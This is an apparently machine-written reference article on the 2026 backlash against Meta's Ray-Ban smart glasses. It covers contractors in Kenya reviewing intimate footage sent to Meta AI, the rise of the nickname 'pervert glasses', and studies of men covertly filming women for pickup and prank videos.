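# The "pervert glasses" backlash against Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses

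## The glasses and what the Swedish newspapers found

"Pervert glasses" is a hostile name for the Ray-Ban smart glasses that Meta, the company behind Facebook and Instagram, makes with the eyewear firm Luxottica. Users of the social network Bluesky adopted the name in March 2026, after two Swedish newspapers reported that contract workers in Kenya were looking at intimate footage from the glasses. It spread to headlines, protests and court cases, and people came to use it mainly against wearers who secretly film strangers.

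### What the camera captures and where it goes

The glasses look like ordinary spectacles or sunglasses, but the frame holds a camera, microphones and speakers and connects to an AI assistant. The wearer can take photos and video, play music from a phone or stream live to Meta's platforms. According to a 2024 Carleton University guide, the wearer presses and holds a button on the frame to use the camera, and a small LED on the front lights up to show other people that it is in use. If something covers the light, the camera does not work and the assistant prompts the wearer to uncover it. European privacy regulators had already complained that the light was small, and it remains disputed whether it warns anyone in practice.

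The wearer can also trigger the camera by speaking. Saying "Hey Meta" wakes the assistant, Meta AI, and the wearer can then ask about whatever is in view. According to UploadVR's *Subcontractors See Intimate Meta AI Visual Queries From Smart Glasses*, Meta added these visual questions in early 2024, about six months after the glasses went on sale, and at first the wearer had to say "Hey Meta, look and tell me" before the question. Meta has since added Live AI, available in the United States and Canada, which lets the wearer hold a continuous conversation with the assistant. In that mode, the glasses can send video clips as well as single frames.

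Where a picture ends up depends on which of these the wearer used. Photos and videos from the ordinary capture function sync to the wearer's phone, and UploadVR is emphatic that neither Meta nor its contractors view them or train AI on them. Gizchina's *Ray-Ban Meta Glasses Have a SERIOUS Privacy Problem You Should Know About* (2026) reports that, according to Meta, captured media stays on the device unless the wearer chooses to share it, but contractors can review what the wearer sends to Meta AI. A contractor may therefore see a photo of a restaurant menu that the wearer took for the assistant to translate.

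When a wearer looks at a houseplant and says "Hey Meta, what kind of plant is this?", the microphones pick up the wake phrase. The assistant infers from the question that it needs a picture, the camera takes a frame, and the recording light comes on. The frame and the question go to Meta's AI, which answers. After an automatic filter blurs faces and number plates, Meta passes a portion of these exchanges to outside contractors in countries where labour is cheap, including Kenya. There a data annotator, a worker who labels images, video or audio so that an AI system can learn from them, sees the frame and may rate whether the answer was accurate and useful. Other tasks are more basic. Help Net Security's *Workers reviewing Meta Ray-Ban footage encounter users’ intimate moments* mentions drawing boxes around parts of an image, and The Decoder mentions describing and sorting the objects in it.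 Meta uses the results to improve later answers. In this dispute, "human review" means that people employed by Meta or its contractors look at or listen to users' material to help improve the AI.

The glasses can also send a picture by accident if they mistake other speech for "Hey Meta" and treat what follows as a question. In early 2024 this would seldom have produced a picture, because the user also had to tell the glasses to look. Late that year Meta let the assistant infer from context whether a question called for the camera. This made the assistant more natural to use, but as UploadVR points out, it also made unintended pictures far more likely, since a misheard phrase and a wrong guess about what the speaker wants are now enough. If someone is undressing in front of the glasses, that picture is sent the same way as the picture of the plant. Meta clearly expects accidental activations,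 because its storage rules cover them. Gizchina reports that the company deletes voice recordings from accidental activations after 90 days and may keep ordinary ones for up to a year, unless the user deletes them sooner.

Accounts differ on how much choice the wearer has. Fortune (2026) wrote in March that the material reached workers because users had opted into sharing data for AI training. UploadVR says that Meta AI offers no way to opt out of human review. The Decoder, citing Meta's terms, reports that the assistant automatically processes speech, text, images and sometimes video, that Meta can share this data with third parties, and that users cannot switch the processing off. According to Gizchina, since April 2025 owners in the United States can no longer refuse storage of their voice recordings and still use voice commands. Taken together, these accounts most plausibly mean that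 the only real choice is whether to use Meta AI, so "opted in" overstates the wearer's control. Wearers who never use the assistant don't deliberately send it anything, but if they do use it, people may review what it receives.

### What the workers in Nairobi described

Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten published their investigation on 27 February 2026, according to TechCabal's *Kenyan workers training Meta’s AI glasses*. The reporters were Ahmed Abdigadir, Julia Lindblom and Naipanoi Lepapa, a freelance journalist based in Kenya. The English text, quoted in Daring Fireball's *Low-Wage Contractors in Kenya See What Users See* (2026), opens at the top of a Nairobi hotel with a nervous man who could lose everything if his employer learned he was there. The employer was Sama, an outsourcing firm that annotated data for Meta.

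The reporters interviewed more than thirty people at various levels of Sama. Several annotated video, images or speech for Meta's AI systems, but some had worked on projects other than the glasses. Those who had seen footage from the glasses described people using the toilet, changing clothes, having sex and watching pornography, and others holding up bank cards and sensitive documents. "We see everything, from living rooms to naked bodies," one said, in a quote reproduced by NDTV. The same worker described sex scenes in which a participant wore the glasses. Gizchina retells another case, in which a man left his glasses recording in a bedroom and his wife then came in and undressed.

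One worker told the newspapers that the people on screen could not have understood what was happening, because "if they knew they wouldn't be recording". That is surely true of accidental recordings. It is less certain for the sex scenes, which the wearer may well have filmed on purpose without knowing that anyone at Meta's contractor would watch. Another worker, quoted in Business Standard (2026), was inclined to blame clumsiness, saying that people record themselves "in the wrong way" without realising it.

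Blurring faces was supposed to reduce the intrusion, but the workers said it did not always work. *Eyes Wide Open*, by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, reports that they told the journalists it failed frequently, though nobody has published a failure rate. UploadVR notes that the workers also complained about other intimate details that stayed visible. Even a perfect filter would have left much of the problem, because blurring a face does not hide a naked body and may not hide the person's identity if a bank card is in the frame.

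The reporters did not gain access to the material the annotators handled or the rooms where they worked. Sama bans personal devices from the workplace to prevent leaks, which also makes it hard for workers to give journalists proof. Claims about what the footage showed therefore rest on testimony, but Meta acknowledges that human review takes place. The interviews are not a reliable guide to how often intimate material turned up, because people remember shocking clips more readily than ordinary images, such as pictures of menus.

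Testimony about what was on annotators' screens also does not establish how some of the clips reached Nairobi. UploadVR attributes them to accidental activation and to Live AI, which fits Meta's account of what it reviews. But the man who left his glasses recording in the bedroom seems to have been using the ordinary video function, and Meta says it does not see those videos unless the wearer shares them. He may have been in a Live AI session, or have shared the file without understanding what that meant. The boundary between private and reviewable recordings may also be less firm than Meta maintains.

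In a brief first response, Meta pointed out that the recording light always comes on when the camera captures imagery, and said that visual data is "first filtered to protect people's privacy". According to Stephenson Harwood, the company also maintains that its privacy notice discloses the possibility of human review. Business Standard reports that Meta's terms do say it will in some cases review what users send to its AI. Many buyers may not have understood this, given that Meta advertised the glasses as built "with your privacy in mind", a phrase The Decoder contrasts with the terms. The recording light is an even weaker answer to this report, because an LED on the front of the frame is meant to inform other people and is of little use to a wearer who does not know that the assistant has been activated.

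Meta's competitors do much the same. Amazon has used contractors to review recordings from Alexa, Google does so for Gemini and Apple for Siri. In 2019, Bloomberg and The Guardian reported that such workers were hearing intimate conversations. Apple responded by making review of Siri recordings opt-in, and Google lets Gemini users opt out. UploadVR considers Meta's case different because the glasses have a camera at eye level, which points at whatever the wearer looks at.

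### The end of the Sama contract

Less than two months after the investigation appeared, Meta ended its contract with Sama. On 16 April 2026 Sama issued redundancy notices to 1,108 workers at its Nairobi centre, most of whom worked on the cancelled contract, according to TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends*. After receiving the notice of termination, Sama had tried and failed to persuade Meta to reconsider. Its country lead, Annepeace Alwala, was conciliatory at that stage, saying that "client programmes evolve" and promising counselling and transition support.

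The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract with the people who saw* quotes Meta as saying it did so because Sama "don't meet our standards". Sama replied, in a statement carried by NDTV, that no one had ever notified it of such a failure and that it stood behind the quality and integrity of its work.

The Next Web treats the episode as a case of workers losing their jobs for talking. Ars Technica's *Meta cuts contractors who reported seeing Ray-Ban Meta users have sex* (2026) implies something similar in its title, though its text only gives the order of events. That order suggests a connection, and most customers would object if a supplier's staff described clients' footage to the press. Yet the two companies' statements do not strictly contradict each other. Meta might have regarded the disclosures themselves as the breach of standards, in which case Sama would have had no earlier warning.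 Meta might also have had commercial reasons that it preferred not to give. Whatever the motive, more than a thousand of the 1,108 people who lost their jobs had not spoken to the reporters.

In November, Perrigo (2026) used a letter to creditors to report, in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*, that Sama was winding down and selling its assets. According to the headline, Sama cited lawsuits, so the loss of Meta's business may not be the only cause.

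### Two complaints about one camera

The Swedish investigation concerned what happens to pictures after the glasses have taken them, and the complaint is that Meta's contractors see what wearers capture. The people most obviously harmed were the wearers, who got less privacy than they expected when they bought the glasses. UploadVR noted at the time that people had long worried about what the glasses meant for others, and that owners now had reason to worry about themselves. Meta could fix this by offering an opt-out, improving its filter, or explaining the practice where buyers would see it.

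The complaint that wearers film people without their consent is older, and it does not depend on Meta reviewing the footage. A man who films a woman on a beach has the video on his phone and can post it online without an annotator ever seeing it, so ending human review would not help her. A recording light that no one could miss would protect people on beaches, but it would not keep footage of a wearer's bank card from reaching annotators in Nairobi.

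Later arguments often combine the complaints of buyers and bystanders, partly because the same lawsuit now contains both. The lawsuit began in March as a claim on behalf of buyers who said Meta had misled them. Clarkson, a lawyer for the plaintiffs, told Fortune (2026) in September that the amended complaint also covers bystanders, whom he described as "people just navigating their way normally through life" until a wearer records them. He said their experience had given rise to the term "perv glasses". In July, the University of Oxford (2026) had published an expert comment, under a headline about the neglect of "those being watched", arguing that the glasses may affect people who never bought a pair.

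The complaints sometimes apply to the same person. The wife in the bedroom was not wearing the glasses, and nothing in the story suggests that she knew they were recording. Her husband's acceptance of Meta's terms could hardly count as hers. She was recorded as a bystander in her own home, and a stranger in Nairobi then watched the footage of her undressing.

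## How the name "pervert glasses" arose and what it accuses

In early March 2026, many people on Bluesky directed their anger over the Swedish report at the glasses themselves, which they renamed "pervert glasses". The report had also given readers other possible targets, including Meta's contractors and its terms of service. Tangermann collected some of the Bluesky posts in *People Are Calling Meta Ray-Bans "Pervert Glasses"* for the technology site Futurism.

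### Four posts on Bluesky

One of the four users Tangermann quotes announced, with mock courage, that there was "no reason for the pervert glasses to exist". Another was glad that people were "settling on the term" and offered bonus points to anyone who posted it with a picture of Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, or who called them Mark Zuckerberg's pervert glasses. A third used that phrase and wanted technology to make it harder "to skeez, creep or perv on the world", and "to protect me from creeps, not smooth the runway for them".

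The fourth post argued that people had to keep saying "pervert glasses" "until our Facebook aunties start calling them that too". The user drew this lesson from Microsoft's recent ban on the word "Microslop" in one of its channels on the chat service Discord. ("Slop" is the usual insult for low-quality AI output.) The ban provoked so much more mockery that Microsoft shut down the whole server.

Two of the four were openly campaigning for the name. It suited their purpose because people who are unlikely to follow a dispute about data annotation can understand two rude words straight away. Some people later repeated the phrase because others had urged them to, so a large number of posts doesn't mean that equally many people had reached that verdict on their own.

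Tangermann wasn't neutral either. His article ran under the label "Mark's Pervert Glasses", and he enjoyed imagining Zuckerberg's fury. He doesn't say how he chose the posts or how many others he read.

### Who said it first

Nobody has a good claim to having coined the phrase. Tangermann names no originator, and the remark about people "settling on the term" implies that it was already in use when that user wrote, perhaps alongside other nicknames. "Creep glasses" was still in use in August, when The Irish Times (2026) listed it with "pervert glasses" as a nickname for the product.

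The closest forerunner of the phrase dates from 3 October 2025, five months before the Bluesky posts. SFist (2025), a San Francisco news site, reported on a man who filmed women at the University of San Francisco with Ray-Ban Meta glasses and posted the videos. It predicted that Meta would leave the "pervert-enabling features" of the glasses intact unless there was a bigger scandal. That wording already combines the insult with the argument that the glasses enable the behaviour. A month later, Boone Ashworth reviewed the second-generation glasses for Wired. He wrote, in a line that Tangermann quotes, "I'm not saying these are glasses for creeps", but then admitted to feeling like one while wearing them.

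Given this background, several people could have coined the phrase independently. Later writers have mostly credited unnamed groups of people. The fashion magazine nss attributes the nickname to "some", and TechRadar's *'Pervert glasses' named word of the year in fresh blow to Meta* attributes it to "some detractors".

### The Swedish report or the pickup videos

Futurism presents the name as a reaction to the Swedish investigation. In Fortune's *Instagram cracks down on growing 'pervert glasses' problem with Meta Ray-Bans*, Sataua (2026) instead says the glasses got the name after prank videos and clips of pickup artists secretly recording women spread across social media. She adds that Wired had reported on such recordings in March. The Economist's *How tech firms hope to beat the backlash against 'pervert glasses'* (2026) similarly says that some people adopted the name after videos emerged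 of men using the glasses to record and harass women. The newsletter This Week in Security, in *Reframing smart glasses as 'pervert glasses'*, traces it to encounters with "creeps". But in August another Fortune article (Fortune, 2026) attributed the name to recordings of people undressing and also mentioned the contractors' review, which is much closer to Futurism's account.

The timing favors Futurism's account. The Swedish newspapers published on 27 February, and the posts followed in early March. Tangermann was writing as this happened, whereas Sataua and The Economist wrote in July and September. By then covert filming had become the bigger story, so it was natural to assume that the name had started there. Wired's report on pickup artists also came out in March and could also have contributed, but Tangermann doesn't mention it, though he quotes Wired's review of the glasses.

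Most likely, the Swedish investigation prompted people who already distrusted the glasses to say so in the same week, but the language of their posts came from an older fear of being secretly filmed. None of the four posts mentions Kenya, contractors or the training of AI. The one user who gives reasons is worried about creeps who film other people, and Tangermann himself says that many of those who were angry had already feared being secretly recorded by someone in unassuming glasses.

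Danielle, a travel host in Florida and former enthusiast, had a similar experience. She told Engadget, in *The Meta Glasses backlash is changing how (or if) people use them*, that she first read about contractors reviewing intimate images. Reports of men filming themselves as they harassed women then convinced her to stop wearing her glasses. Her explanation of who spoiled the product doesn't mention the contractors: "A lot of men and their behaviors have ruined this product."

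Meta's replies also changed. Its March statement to Futurism covered only how it handles material that users share and the contractors who sometimes review it, and did not address people's fear of the wearers themselves. Sataua reports that in July Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, promised to remove pickup-line videos that harass people, and that Meta said the glasses would disable their camera if they detected tampering with the recording light. Thorin Klosowski of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told her that concern had once centred on Meta's data practices, but that people now worried just as much about ordinary users in public.

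### Whom the name accuses

The name "pervert glasses" is ambiguous because English lets one noun modify another without specifying how the two are related. The accusation could be that the wearers are perverts, that Meta designed the glasses for perverts, or that a pervert elsewhere is looking through them.

The early posts give the least support to the idea that Meta's reviewers are the voyeurs, although the name took off because of a story about those reviewers. No quoted user blames them, and the workers in Nairobi had described footage they were given at work. The possessive in "Mark Zuckerberg's pervert glasses" comes closest to this accusation, since it might cast Zuckerberg or his company as the voyeur. But the user who wrote this went on to complain about technology that makes things easier for creeps, which makes Zuckerberg the supplier. Futurism went further than these users and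 used the name to condemn Meta's own conduct, putting the label "Pervert Glasses" above Tangermann's *Meta Lied About Its Smart Glasses Protecting User Privacy*, which covers the buyers' lawsuit against the company.

The posts give more support to an accusation against wearers. In the third post, the creep is the person wearing the glasses, though the user does not say that every wearer is one. By the summer, others were less careful. Will Kujawa, a freelance video producer, told Engadget that after he posted that he might buy a pair, commenters said anyone who wore them was "basically a predator or a creep". Engadget also found that Bluesky users regularly proposed punching wearers in the face.

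Wearers can be accused of covert filming even when they aren't using the camera. At an open-air performance of *A Midsummer Night's Dream* this summer, the parent of a young cast member accused The Economist's correspondent of secretly filming the show. He had lost the charging case for his Ray-Bans a year earlier and had since used them only as sunglasses. He has felt creepy wearing them since the accusation.

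The posts fit best with an accusation against the device. In them, the glasses have "no reason" to exist, and technology makes things easier for creeps. But saying that a device is made for voyeurs can mean either that Meta intended this use or that the design makes voyeurism easy, and the four posts offer no evidence for either claim. The third post needs only the weaker claim, about design, since a company can make voyeurism easier without wanting to. That claim is also easier to test, by checking whether people notice the camera and its light. Showing that Meta intended voyeurs to benefit would take evidence from inside the company. Taken literally, the claim that the glasses have no reason to exist is false, since people use them to take calls, listen to music and translate menus.

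The Macquarie Dictionary's definition later supported this reading. The dictionary, which records Australian English, made "pervert glasses" its word of the year in November. *'Pervert glasses' named Macquarie Dictionary's 2026 Word of the Year* (Hollingworth, 2026) gives the entry as a colloquial plural noun meaning "camera glasses; smart glasses", with no mention of the wearer. Daily Baltic's *Macquarie names pervert glasses its word of the year* (2026), which summarises a commentary by Kristjan Port for the Estonian broadcaster ERR, explains that the term describes the equipment rather than glasses worn by a sexually deviant person.

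This distinction is sound but does little to help people who wear the glasses. If everyone calls a man's glasses pervert glasses, some people will judge him for wearing them, as Kujawa discovered. The definition also covers other companies' products. Anthony Spadafora, writing in Tom's Guide and quoted in The Week's *Smart glasses*, feared that people would soon shun anyone in "any high-tech frames", including display glasses that typically don't record video.

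### From Bluesky to bus stops

The name had a second, larger surge in the summer. In June 2026 Meta and EssilorLuxottica, which owns Ray-Ban, released three new frames in 26 styles, starting at $299 and carrying Meta's name without Ray-Ban's. Engadget's view on 10 July was that criticism had intensified after this cheaper range appeared and after reports of an unreleased facial recognition feature. Both would give bystanders more to worry about, because the range would put more cameras on the street and the feature would let wearers identify the people they see. But Engadget didn't claim to know the cause, and said only that "for whatever reason" the backlash now seemed to be having an effect.

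In the week before that article, "Meta Glasses" trended repeatedly on Threads, Meta's own social network. This is good evidence that users were annoyed but weaker evidence that they had adopted the insult, because the trending phrase was the product's ordinary name. Better evidence that the insult was spreading came on 19 July, when the American broadcaster Kim Komando titled an episode of her consumer-technology show *Meta's smart glasses. AKA "pervert glasses"* (2026). The episode summary said that owners were hiding their glasses in a drawer because of the nickname. Her website claims more than 510 radio stations across the United States, and a programme like hers is where the Facebook aunties of the March post would be most likely to hear the phrase.

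In July, activists in London replaced several Meta advertisements with imitations that kept the official look and most of the official text. One called the glasses "the biggest advance in pervert technology since the trenchcoat", according to Android Authority's *Only Ray-Ban execs can see the humor in 'pervert' smart glasses ad* (2026). Another appeared near Meta's headquarters. MediaPost's *Meta Responds To 'Pervert Glasses' Backlash* (2026) identifies the group as Everyone Hates Elon, named for its hostility to Elon Musk, and describes an altered bus-stop advertisement featuring Kylie Jenner, whom Meta had hired to promote the new glasses.

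The trenchcoat was a shrewd choice. It wasn't designed for flashers, and most people who own one only want to keep dry, but it became a joke about flashers because an ordinary coat hides what its owner is about to do. The activists were saying the same of glasses with a camera in them. With the slogan, they direct most of their contempt at the device and leave room for innocent wearers.

Meta had also somewhat invited this treatment with its own commercial. As 404 Media describes it, Jenner takes black spray paint from her closet, drives to a billboard of her own face and sprays "XO, KYLIE" beside it. 404 Media also writes that the public had seen the brand associated almost exclusively with people such as cops and "unemployed creeps". Meta presumably used a celebrity to improve that reputation.

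Leonardo Del Vecchio, Ray-Ban's president and EssilorLuxottica's chief strategy officer, took the trenchcoat poster as a joke. He shared a picture of it on Instagram with a laughing emoji, then wrote in another post, "If we can't laugh about it why should anyone trust us?" Both posts were Instagram stories that disappeared after 24 hours, but the press had already reported them. His joke did not answer the poster's serious complaint about secret filming, and it gave the slogan more publicity.

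### In and out of quotation marks

By the end of July the business press was using the name in headlines, though usually as other people's term. Sataua's headline in Fortune puts "pervert glasses" in quotation marks, and her article attributes the name to "the internet". The Economist also quotes it and says "some" use it. On 1 September The Week asked in a headline whether smart glasses were the preferred eyewear for creeps, and put "pervert glasses" in quotation marks below it.

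The quotation marks around "pervert glasses" attribute the judgement to someone else, but a headline that uses the phrase still spreads it. Someone who only skims Fortune's headline about a growing "pervert glasses" problem learns the insult and reads that the problem exists. Dave Lee of Bloomberg, quoted in The Week, warned Apple, which is planning its own smart glasses, that once hardware has that label, "it's hard to turn things around".

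Futurism used the name as its own label from the beginning, yet put it in quotation marks in the 27 August headline of Tangermann's *Meta Working on "Kill Switch" in Face of Overwhelming Disgust* (2026). Tangermann's stories therefore carried the name both with and without quotation marks, which shows that outlets did not simply start with the marks and drop them as the phrase became familiar. Convention probably explains some of this, since a site can joke in the label above a headline, while the headline has to work when shared without the article.

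The dictionary's choice gave editors a fresh reason to print the phrase. Euronews' *'Pervert glasses' named Word of the Year by Macquarie dictionary* (2026) noted that the phrase followed "enshittification" in 2024 and "AI slop" in 2025, both also complaints about technology. On 6 December, The Irish Times' *Maxxing, mogging and pervert glasses* (2026) printed the phrase in a headline without quotation marks, which means little because the headline was a list of fashionable words. The photo caption is more telling because it begins "Pervert glasses:" and then mentions Meta's Ray-Bans, as though the phrase were the ordinary name for the glasses pictured.

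### What the public thought

Four posts chosen by a journalist are decent evidence of what some angry people meant in March, but they show almost nothing about how many others agreed. Bluesky users don't represent the population of any country, and people who liked the glasses or had never heard of them had little reason to join in.

A better measure comes from a survey conducted before the scandal by the CNIL, France's data protection regulator. It surveyed 2,128 people online between 22 and 29 January 2026, using a sample chosen to represent French adults. In CNIL's *Smart glasses* (2026), published on 29 June, 67% said smart glasses pose a risk to people's privacy. Respondents also expressed distrust, unease, worry and annoyance. Their concerns included consent and the use of people's images, misuse with AI, such as deepfakes, and what happens to the data the glasses collect.

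The last interviews took place a month before the Swedish newspapers published, so French adults did not need to hear about Nairobi or learn a rude name to distrust the product. They were already worried about both other people's cameras and the companies that receive the data. This supports the view that the investigation brought out an existing suspicion.

With a random sample of that size, the margin of error would be about two percentage points either side of 67%. What people meant by their answer is more uncertain. It is easy to agree that a product poses a privacy risk, and someone who does may still buy it, as millions of people have with smartphones. The survey also covered smart glasses in general, in only one country, and included no question about whether wearers are perverts.

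A survey from January also cannot show whether the name changed anyone's mind. Finding out would require asking a similar sample the same questions after the summer. Sataua and Engadget, two of the fuller accounts of the July backlash, cite no opinion poll. Engadget relied on interviews with five creators, photographers and other users. All five knew about the hostility online, but none had received an unwelcome comment in person. One of them, Martino Wong, thought the backlash was more prominent in English-speaking parts of the internet.

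The public chose the same winner as the Macquarie Dictionary's committee, but the vote does not measure opinion of the glasses, since someone who wears a pair could have voted for "pervert glasses" because it was funny. According to Hawkesbury Gazette's *'Pervert glasses' wins Macquarie Dictionary's word of the year* (2026), voters picked three favourites from a shortlist of 19 new words and meanings. The runners-up included "AI;DR", for a text that looks too machine-made to be worth reading.

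## Secretly filmed pickup and prank videos

By the summer of 2026, anger at the glasses centred on videos in which a man wearing them tries a chat-up line on a woman he doesn't know, in a shop or on a beach. He films her reaction from eye level without telling her, then posts the clip online. These videos are known as "rizz", slang for charm, or "cold approach", meaning an approach to a stranger. Prank videos are filmed the same way, but the wearer wants to provoke confusion or anger instead of getting a phone number. His target is often a cashier or another worker who can't easily walk away.

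Street interviews also put strangers on camera, but the interviewer usually holds out a microphone or a phone, so people can refuse before they say anything. Some creators use smart glasses to film everyday life. Fast Company Middle East mentions Elizabetheatsnyc, who has won millions of followers by filming her visits to businesses and her conversations with strangers. Her videos are much less hostile than the pickup clips, but strangers who haven't noticed the camera have no more say in whether they are filmed.

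Journalists sometimes hide cameras too. CJR's *Always On* (2026) follows Jonathan Choe, a correspondent for the conservative group Turning Point USA, who switched to Ray-Ban Metas to record secretly near Skid Row, the centre of homelessness in Los Angeles. The usual defence of hidden-camera reporting is that it reveals something people would conceal from an open camera. That defence doesn't apply to pickup videos, because the encounter happens only because the wearer starts it.

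Criminal voyeurism generally means watching or recording someone in a private act, such as undressing. Women in pickup videos are mostly clothed and in public, so these videos seldom qualify. *Is it illegal to make online videos of someone without their consent* (Basu, 2026) argues that the harm comes from combining covert filming with an intrusive focus on the body and large-scale publication. It adds that these videos make a person easy for strangers to find and target, which goes beyond the ordinary experience of being seen in public.

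### What happened to the people in the videos

In an early case from the autumn of 2025, the University of San Francisco's public safety office warned students that a man in Ray-Ban Meta sunglasses was approaching women with "unwanted comments and inappropriate dating questions" and might be posting the encounters online. Several people had complained about him, and the university asked anyone else who met him to call its dispatchers. SFist found his anonymous Instagram account, which had about 30 posts and 1,200 followers. When a woman told him she had a boyfriend, he would often ask, "Do you want two?" The women didn't seem to realise that he was filming.

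A BBC investigation in January 2026 found dozens of male influencers secretly filming women with Meta's glasses for TikTok and Instagram, according to *Smart glasses and privacy*, a commentary by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg. The campaign group Good Law Project says there are hundreds of these videos. One of the women, Dilara, was 21 and on her lunch break when a man started talking to her. His video of her got 1.3 million views on TikTok. In another BBC account, a woman's phone number appeared with the video, and strangers called her for weeks. Men also came to her workplace and repeated lines from the video.

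In March, Wired reported that the people making such videos included aspiring influencers and pickup artists, men who practise and often teach techniques for seducing strangers. According to Sataua, Wired found that the women often did not realise they had been recorded.

Some wearers sought out women who were at particular risk if strangers could identify them. 404 Media's *Meta's Ray-Ban Glasses Users Film and Harass Massage Parlor Workers* describes Instagram videos in which men enter massage parlours across the United States and ask the workers for sex. Some of the women laugh or don't understand, but a few discuss specific acts and prices. Accounts with hundreds of thousands of followers posted these videos. Some videos show the parlour's sign as the man walks in, so viewers and the police could find the women. 404 Media notes that in 2021 a man shot and killed eight people at massage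 parlours. The workers did not appear to know that they were being filmed or that the videos were posted, and some may still not know.

Women who do find out they were filmed often learn it from someone they know. When a man approached a woman named Zanjani, she politely told him she had a boyfriend and thought no more about it. A week later, a friend forwarded her an Instagram video of the whole conversation. She told The Independent that she believed he was deliberately targeting "intoxicated women, vulnerable women". CBS News interviewed Toluwa Omitowoju in August for *Woman covertly filmed by Meta AI smart glasses* (2026). She learned about her video when friends and people she hadn't spoken to in years sent it to her. She estimated it had "probably over 200,000 views" across several platforms.

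The women who speak to reporters are therefore likely to be those whose videos spread widely enough to reach an acquaintance. Someone whose clip drew 300 views in another country may never hear of it. So the known cases are a poor guide to how many people wearers have filmed, and their published view counts are probably higher than is usual for such videos.

Getting a video removed can be difficult even after its subject finds it. A man filmed a woman whom the BBC calls Alice in a London shopping centre, and his video drew about 40,000 views. Techwalla's *Smart Glasses Privacy Concerns* reports that he offered to take it down for a fee when she contacted him. Digital Trends' *The privacy nightmare of smart glasses turns real* calls this extortion. A man also filmed Anne-Marie, a British events organiser, while she was on holiday in Malta. She told CNN, in a report carried by the Texas station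 KVIA, that police in both countries said they could do nothing. Instagram and TikTok eventually removed the videos after she reported them.

The best-documented case took place on 29 March 2026, when Shubnam, a transfeminine graphic designer and artist who uses the pronoun "they", joined a protest in Delhi against a bill on transgender people's rights. Many of the protesters had not come out, so the organisers had posted volunteers to discourage filming. A content creator called Parley recorded Shubnam anyway through Ray-Ban Metas, according to Rebelo's *An Indian Trans Person's Harrowing Encounter Fuels Backlash* (2026). The News Minute's *First a prankster, now a policeman* adds that he specialises in "ragebait", pranks meant to make people angry.

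Parley waited about eight weeks before posting an edited clip of Shubnam telling him off. Shubnam learned of it from a text message on 26 May. Transphobic abuse and AI-made memes followed. "Everyone recognizes me from the meme," Shubnam told Rebelo. Their video reply reached only a fraction of the clip's audience.

Instagram users who reported Parley's clip got an automated reply saying it did not break the rules. Three weeks later, after the clip had drawn millions of views, Meta deleted it under pressure from LGBTQIA+ groups. A Meta spokesperson told Rebelo that the glasses have a recording light and that users are responsible for behaving respectfully. In July, Shubnam was still working with a lawyer and a charity, the Rati Foundation, to remove new copies as they appeared. The volunteers at the protest could ask people to lower their phones, but they had little chance of spotting a man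 filming through his glasses.

### The Sydney study of 350 videos

In August 2026, Joanne Gray, Milica Stilinovic, Marcus Carter and Ben Egliston of the University of Sydney released a preprint, *Harm Through the '#RizzCam'*, a systematic study of pickup videos. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Show How Meta's 'Pervert Glasses' Are Used to Harass Women*, the researchers searched Instagram for hashtags and keywords that pickup artists commonly use and collected 350 videos posted between September 2023 and March 2026. Each video had to show someone approaching a woman in a public or semi-public place with no sign that she had invited it. The researchers kept videos that looked staged or scripted, reasoning that intent is hard to judge from a clip and that even a performance can help make such approaches seem normal.

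The University of Sydney's *Smart glasses pose new harassment risks, new research suggests* (2026) reports early findings. The researchers classified around 60% of the interactions in a subset of covert videos, shot from the wearer's point of view, as potential harassment. Many of the women looked uneasy or tried to get away, and some of the men persisted after a refusal. Hong (2026), in *People are going to extreme lengths to stop themselves from being filmed*, applies the 60% to all the videos, but the university's narrower claim is more likely to be right because the researchers work there. Around 43% of the videos analysed exposed the women to abusive comments, some of which revealed personal details. That is about 150 videos if the figure refers to the full collection.

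The researchers also found "a clear correlation" between how covert the filming seemed and how severe the harassment was. They describe covertness in terms of "filming modality", so a hidden camera at eye level presumably ranked as more covert than a phone in plain view. Severity presumably reflected behaviour such as persisting after a refusal. But neither the university nor 404 Media gives the scales, the strength of the correlation or how often two people grading the same clip agreed.

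These details matter because the researchers had to judge covertness from the footage. A grader who sees that a woman is uncomfortable may well conclude that she hasn't noticed a camera. If that raises the covertness grade, her discomfort counts towards both measures, and the grading itself would produce part of the correlation.

Even if the correlation were sound, its cause would be unknown. A hidden camera may embolden a man, since the woman can't object to filming she doesn't know about. Men who ignore a refusal may also be more willing to hide a camera, in which case they might behave just as badly without one. Or women who see a camera may walk away quickly, leaving the man with nothing worth posting. A more visible camera would help most if concealment emboldens men or keeps women in the conversation, and much less if the glasses simply attract men who would harass women anyway.

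Searching by hashtag was a sensible way to find pickup videos, but the study cannot be used to estimate what share of wearers harass people or what share of footage from the glasses shows harassment, because someone who films a child's football match has no reason to label the clip "rizz". The search would also have missed pickup videos without the usual labels, videos that Instagram had already deleted and anything posted only on TikTok. Creators who label their clips are presumably the most eager for an audience, and they may behave worse than other wearers who approach strangers.

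Keeping the staged videos, however, means counting women who agreed beforehand to play the annoyed stranger. Those videos may still teach men to harass others, but the women in them weren't secretly filmed. Without knowing how many videos were staged, nobody can turn the 60% into a share of real women who were harassed. Staging could also inflate the correlation, because someone scripting a "hidden camera" clip has good reason to include a dramatic rejection. The study is much stronger evidence that many such videos exist. Even if half of the 350 were performances, 175 would show men approaching women who had not agreed to take part.

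### How an audience rewards the filming

Men who post their pickup attempts get a video even when the woman refuses. The man at the University of San Francisco appears to have had no success with any of the women, but he filled an Instagram account with their rejections. Anger can be even more useful than a refusal. NDTV's *US Woman Secretly Filmed Using Smartglasses By Influencer* reports that a man admitted pretending to speak poor English in a supermarket to provoke a reaction for views. The woman he filmed, who streams on Twitch as Herculyse, sobbed when she found the video.

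This also gives the wearer a reason to hide the camera. People who know someone is filming may leave, refuse or start to perform, which would spoil a video that promises a genuine reaction. Asking permission afterwards is risky too, because the women who react most strongly are probably the least likely to agree.

For pickup artists, the videos are also advertisements and lessons. The University of Sydney team calls the footage "social proof" because it shows others that a man can approach women. 404 Media adds that followers watch for instruction as well as entertainment. Stilinovic says the influencer Andrew Tate advises pickup artists to ask for a woman's Instagram handle instead of her phone number because it seems less pushy. But if the video goes online, commenters may be able to track down the handle and use it to find her name and location.

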